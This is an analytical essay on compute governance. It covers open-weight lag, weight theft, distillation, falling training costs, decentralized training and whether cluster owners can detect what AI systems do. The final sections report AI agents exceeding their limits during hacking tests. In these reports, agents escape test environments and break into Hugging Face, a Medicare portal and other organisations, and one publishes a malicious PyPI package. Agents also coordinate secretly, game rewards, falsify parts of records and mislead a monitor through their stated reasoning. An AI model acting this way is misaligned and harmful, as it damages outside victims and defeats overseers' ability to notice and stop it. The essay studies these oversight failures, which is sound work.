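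A foreign developer is harder to control. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. If that finding is right, the Commerce Department had withdrawn an American model while a Chinese one with the same ability stayed available. The department could not withdraw Kimi by writing to Moonshot. It could try to limit the chips available for Moonshot's next model, but that would not affect copies of Kimi already running outside its reach.

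## How far frontier AI depends on large clusters

Control over large clusters is most useful if a new ability stays inside them for a long time. Moonshot published Kimi's weights, so copies can run beyond the Commerce Department's reach. Someone could also steal a model's weights, a rival could train its own model on that model's answers, and a later developer could reproduce the same ability with far less compute. Training could move out of large data centres altogether.

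### Published weights

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, according to an estimate that Epoch AI published in May. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher outright.

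The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was nearly twice as large on private tests as on public ones.

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months. But the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

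Building a model that trails the leaders by only four months still takes a large cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. At the speed Heim and colleagues assumed, that would take about 2,200 H100s running for 90 days. A government that controlled every cluster of that size could prevent Moonshot from training the next Kimi, though the company reportedly found its chips for K3 in Thailand. The government could not do anything about a model that was already public.

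Running the published model takes much less hardware. According to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s, which together cost about $1.1 million at 2025 prices.

### Stolen weights

Theft weakens compute control more than publication does, because the thief gets the newest model with no lag. The thief needs access to a machine that holds the weights in readable form and a way to send them out. Copying out a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 26 days, which would give its security staff more time to notice.

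The two clearest public cases are older, and both were leaks by people who had been given access. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. Neither model was at the frontier. The public record is a poor guide to how often thefts happen, because developers may not notice or announce them.

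A thief who steals a model but has no large cluster cannot train its successor. The stolen copy will keep all its abilities but fall behind newer models within months.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation trains one model on a stronger model's answers and does not require access to the stronger model's weights. The people collecting the answers look like a large number of ordinary paying customers to the stronger model's owner.

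In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to The Standard. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026).

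In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had also distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. The Chinese embassy in Washington called this "entirely unfounded". The dates make it doubtful that Fable was K3's main source. Fable was publicly available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. Hamit reports that some industry experts raised the same doubt. The exchanges with older Claude models that Anthropic described in February would have come early enough to help Moonshot make K3.

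Distillation also doesn't replace most of the compute. If each of the 16 million answers contained 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, they would total 32 billion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research model that is training on 18 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many. A follower therefore still needs a cluster for the main stage of training and probably uses the answers mostly to refine the result. The US State Department said in a cable in April that distilled models can match the original on selected tests without matching its full performance.

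The owner of the chips that run the stronger model can do little about distillation, because the questions sent to the model look like ordinary use. The developer can close suspicious accounts or withdraw the model, as happened in June for other reasons.

### Cheaper training

Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. One method is to divide a model into "experts" and use only some of them for each token. Marin, a model Open Athena describes, has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so this design needs roughly a twenty-third of the compute of a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for each token. Better data can help as much as better design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for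 most of the gain usually credited to algorithms.

Researchers disagree widely on how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance is falling. The usual figure, a fall by a factor of about 3 each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale and estimates a faster fall, by a factor of about 6 each year.

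MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16 to 60 times per year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and fits its trend to the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. It therefore measures how little compute someone needs to match a known result. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper that gives the estimate of 6, agrees that 3 is too low as a measure of catching up.

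MIRI's range probably overstates the progress. Later developers may have tuned their models to the tests. A developer that distils a leading developer's model also benefits from the compute used to train that model, which doesn't appear in its own total. A model that works through long intermediate steps uses more compute for each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

The result also depends heavily on which models one compares. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train, about 86 times as many as Kimi. But GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scores higher than both and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, only 11 times as many as Kimi. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

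Catching up matters most for compute governance, because the worry is that someone outside the controlled clusters will reproduce a dangerous ability. The higher estimates are therefore more relevant, even though they are the least certain.

### One capability after three years

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 operations today, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A developer would need about 191,000 H100s to do that in 90 days. If the number of operations required falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will fall by a factor of 27 in three years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, it will fall by a factor of 216. The last column shows when 10,000 H100s would be enough. Scher and colleagues thought a cluster of about that size was the smallest that governments could probably find.

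| Yearly fall in compute | Operations needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 7,100 | 2 years 8 months |
| 6 times | 2.3 × 10^24 | 880 | 1 year 8 months |
| 16 times | 1.2 × 10^23 | 47 | 13 months |
| 60 times | 2.3 × 10^21 | 1 | 9 months |

In the bottom row, one chip reproduces Grok 4 in three months, which is hard to believe. This suggests that 60-fold progress each year could not last three years, even if it happened for a shorter time.

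A research project, Marin, is already training a model on the scale of the second row. The run should take about 2.7 × 10^24 operations on 11 racks of Nvidia chips over three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 792. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive donated the compute.

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. The chips for today's run would cost about $6 billion at 2025 prices. Three years later, the chips to reproduce its result would cost about $100 million if the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, and about $12 million if it falls by a factor of 6.

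Meanwhile, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued, the largest run in three years would take about 6 × 10^28 operations. That would be about 3,400 times the compute then needed to match today's frontier capability if that requirement falls threefold a year, and 27,000 times if it falls sixfold. The owners of the largest clusters can use the more efficient methods too, so they should stay ahead.

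Control of compute could therefore give lasting control over frontier models but not over any fixed level of capability. A government might control every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s and none of the smaller ones. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, today's dangerous capabilities will be achievable on uncontrolled clusters in less than three years, although the best models will still come from the controlled ones.

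Whether a temporary lead is enough depends on the danger. A government worried about a rival's army may care mainly about staying ahead, and a lead of a year or two could be very useful. If the danger is a model that can help a small group make a pathogen, a lead gives people time to prepare defences, but it doesn't make the model any less dangerous when the group gets it.

A fixed compute threshold soon misses capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, yet it scores about as well as Grok 4. A regulator could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to watch many more clusters.

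The frontier may not stay so far ahead. A run of 6 × 10^28 operations would need about 24 million H100s for 90 days, more than the roughly 20 million that exist today. The trend can continue only if chips get much faster, companies build many more of them, or runs last longer. The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it on many tests.

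However, a shortage of large clusters might slow improvement in methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some methods help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts the compute needed for large models by a factor of 10 to 50. Researchers with small clusters might not discover the next such method, although they could copy it once someone else published it.

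### Training across many sites

The calculations so far assume that all training takes place in one cluster, where fast links let the chips exchange results after every step. If chips exchanged results that often over ordinary home connections, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

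A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, and then the sites combine their changes. To reduce traffic further, they can send only the largest changes and round them. Training this way lowers the model's quality somewhat. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5, and quality falls further as more sites join.

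Covenant-72B is the largest completed run of this kind in both compute and model size, according to its paper, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Strangers could join and leave freely, and a blockchain system scored their contributions. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the rule of thumb. The model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023.

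Two other projects have rival claims to the record. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the model was trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, for two days on 48 chips, to show that the system worked. This took about 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. The company 0G advertises a method for training models of 107 billion parameters, but concedes that it is comparing a training framework with Covenant's finished model.

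Runs like these are far below frontier scale. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) nevertheless treats such runs as "frontier-scale" training outside corporate data centres.

The gap is closing, though. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown 5-fold. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to do so this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

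They could reach an older level of capability much sooner. A network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a protein-simulation project that is the largest volunteer project of its kind, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That roughly matches the first row of the table, so even at the slowest rate of progress, such a network could reproduce today's capability in about three years, or somewhat longer because of the losses from working over the internet.

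Small sites are hard to regulate by counting chips. Eight B200s have slightly more computing capacity than the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows outside declared facilities. Each Orion participant contributed one older chip, far below that limit. But a network can depend on a company that governments can regulate. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A US order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run, at least until the participants found another service.

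Large companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres. Google researchers developed one version in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training at one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines how a far larger run could be split across about a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first.

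Such sites would still be easy to find, and one company would own or rent them all. The main change is that each host country would have less power over the training, because the others could continue if it closed its data centre. In the earlier example of pooled chips, countries B and C would have a better chance of finishing together after A seized its share. So far, however, the evidence comes from a much smaller model than the one they would be training.

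### Running many copies

Supporters of compute governance can answer that doing the work of a large organisation takes many copies of a model, and therefore a large cluster.

Suppose one copy of a model like Kimi K3, running on 35 H100s, can run 100 agents at once. A criminal group that wants ten agents to look for flaws in a hospital's software needs only 35 chips. A ruler who wants 100,000 agents to replace disloyal officials needs 35,000 chips, which outsiders could probably find and might be able to disable. Control of compute is therefore much more useful against the ruler than against the criminals.

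Some evidence suggests that compute limits how much AI people can use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Anthropic's purchases of expensive short-term compute also suggest a shortage. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has 550,000 of Nvidia's recent chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, and a thief could not hide a cluster close to that size. But a shortage among companies with millions of customers doesn't show that a smaller user would run short of compute.

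Running a given capability also takes fewer chips over time. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters that fits on a single H100 chip. It scores well above the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on Epoch AI's index. Part of the improvement comes from letting the model reason for longer, so each answer takes more computing than the model's size suggests. Even so, an ability that only the world's leading developer could offer in 2023 was available to anyone with one H100 less than two and a half years later.

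## Whether owners know what AI systems do on their hardware

Whoever runs a large cluster can switch off the models running on it, but they have to know there is a reason to. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Both companies could have stopped the tests at any time, but they didn't realise what their agents were doing until days or months later.

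The companies had control throughout in the sense that they could stop a system whenever they chose. But they had little control in the sense of being able to prevent harm, because they didn't know when a system needed to be stopped.

### How long the companies took to find out

OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

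Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, a testing partner, and both companies wrongly believed the environment had no internet access.

The table also includes an OpenAI agent's breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Where the exact day is uncertain, the delay is given as a range, calculated using the first and last days of the month.

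| Case | Conduct began | Company knew | Company told outsiders | Time before the company knew | Time from knowing to telling those affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The Australian government on 10 September | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
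| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April | 24 July | The organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |

Most of the delay in disclosing the incidents came before the companies knew about them. If the companies had disclosed the incidents as soon as they found out, the news would have come one day earlier in the Hugging Face case, six days earlier in Anthropic's and 10 to 40 days earlier in Australia. A legal duty to report incidents quickly would have helped less than noticing them sooner.

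Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers and that the company didn't know which model was behind the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its staff had found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

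Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The criticism looks fair. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test records also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

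### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI knew about some of the activity. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early the next day.

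Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how significant the agents' communication was. It has since promised to clarify who may decide to pause or end a test.

This is close to the gap that Rosenbacke and colleagues described between technical and institutional control. OpenAI could stop the tests and had some of the information, but the information didn't reach anyone who understood it and would act on it. Apart from a short interruption in early July, the hacking tests continued until 19 July, 22 days after the alert of 27 June.

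Hugging Face depended on OpenAI to use the off switch. It would have made little difference to Hugging Face whether OpenAI lacked control on 27 June or had control and made a bad decision, as someone who thinks an off switch is enough could argue. The distinction might matter to a court assigning blame.

### What stopping achieved

Nobody at OpenAI deliberately ended the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, but METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. It could protect its own servers without knowing whose agents they were, but it couldn't switch the agents off. On 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

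That activity set off an alert at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July the company shut down one more version that it had missed. Even a developer dealing with its own models, and with strong reason to hurry, took ten days to stop all the copies it eventually found.

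Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, but this was too late to interrupt the three incidents. In one of them, a model had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it.

In another incident, the model itself stopped after concluding that its target was real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack.

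The companies later paused much larger parts of their work. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, and paused again in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of the riskier parts of its training. By 31 August most of that training had resumed, but some was still waiting for human review.

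These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop its own systems once it decides to, but weaker evidence that it could stop a system that tries to stay on. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents, and OpenAI found little sign that its agents had tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score.

Knowing what a model is doing also allows a smaller intervention than switching it off. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to win rewards without doing the tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from an earlier version. Someone who could see only how busy the chips were could have stopped the run, but would have had no reason to go back three days.

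### Who owned the machines

OpenAI ran the agents at least partly on rented cloud machines. Its report doesn't name the cloud company, but Willison quotes an OpenAI talk that mentions a service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Microsoft owned some of the machines. According to OpenAI, its own monitoring raised the alerts and its own staff stopped the agents, so legal ownership of the machines seems to have played no part.

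It is also unclear who owned the machines in Irregular's test environment. Irregular ran that environment without knowing that it was connected to the internet, and Anthropic, which had the models, didn't know either.

Hugging Face probably didn't own the servers it ran in public clouds, but it caught the intruders because it monitored activity on them. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. If they owned their computers, that didn't help them detect the intrusion.

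Modal is the clearest case involving a company that rents out computing power. OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's program and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted by Willison (2026), said the customer had left the program open to misuse and that the agents had not compromised Modal's platform. If so, the agents used the platform to attack another company without breaching the platform's own security.

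Property rights mattered more after the intrusion, because they gave the victims a possible legal claim. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

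Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988 and led to a conviction under the same law. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean to do so much damage, while nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

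A civil claim for carelessness might be easier to make, and the decision of 27 June could be important evidence. But a successful lawsuit would only compensate Hugging Face after the attack.

### What a landlord would have known

Suppose one cloud company owned all the machines on which OpenAI ran the July tests, and its contract let it cut off any customer whose work endangered others. Between 8 and 13 July, it would have seen heavy chip use and network traffic, both normal for OpenAI. On 16 July it would have read about an unexplained attack, and on 21 July it would have learned that OpenAI was responsible, two days after OpenAI had begun stopping the tests. The company could not have used its right to intervene during the attack because it would not have known that OpenAI's work was endangering anyone.

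A complaint from the victim, Hugging Face, could have reached the cloud company sooner. Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of an OpenAI server, which the cloud company could have matched to its customer. But if the company couldn't tell OpenAI's jobs apart, it would have had to either close much of OpenAI's account or ask OpenAI to deal with the problem.

The landlord would have learned much more from reading the agents' records, if OpenAI had allowed it, but the work would have been expensive. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free API credits to study about 1,300 records and the message board. The team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified part of what the record showed, though only in small tests as far as the team could tell.

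A more practical lease would require the tenant to share its own alarms. When its monitoring system flags worrying behaviour, OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. A lease could require OpenAI to notify the landlord at the same time as its staff, and let the landlord suspend the work if nobody at OpenAI responded. An outside evaluator with access to the records could confirm that the alarm was serious without showing the landlord any trade secrets.

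The hardware's owner would still depend on the quality of the tenant's monitoring. OpenAI says its new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it already knew what to look for when it made that judgement. Anthropic tested a new monitor on its own incidents and found that it would have missed the one involving the PyPI package, because the model's stated reasoning misled the monitor.

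Even if the alarm worked, the landlord would face a difficult choice. Under such a lease, the landlord would have received the 27 June alert along with OpenAI's staff. It would then have had to decide whether to shut down a customer whose own experts knew more than it did and saw no need to stop.
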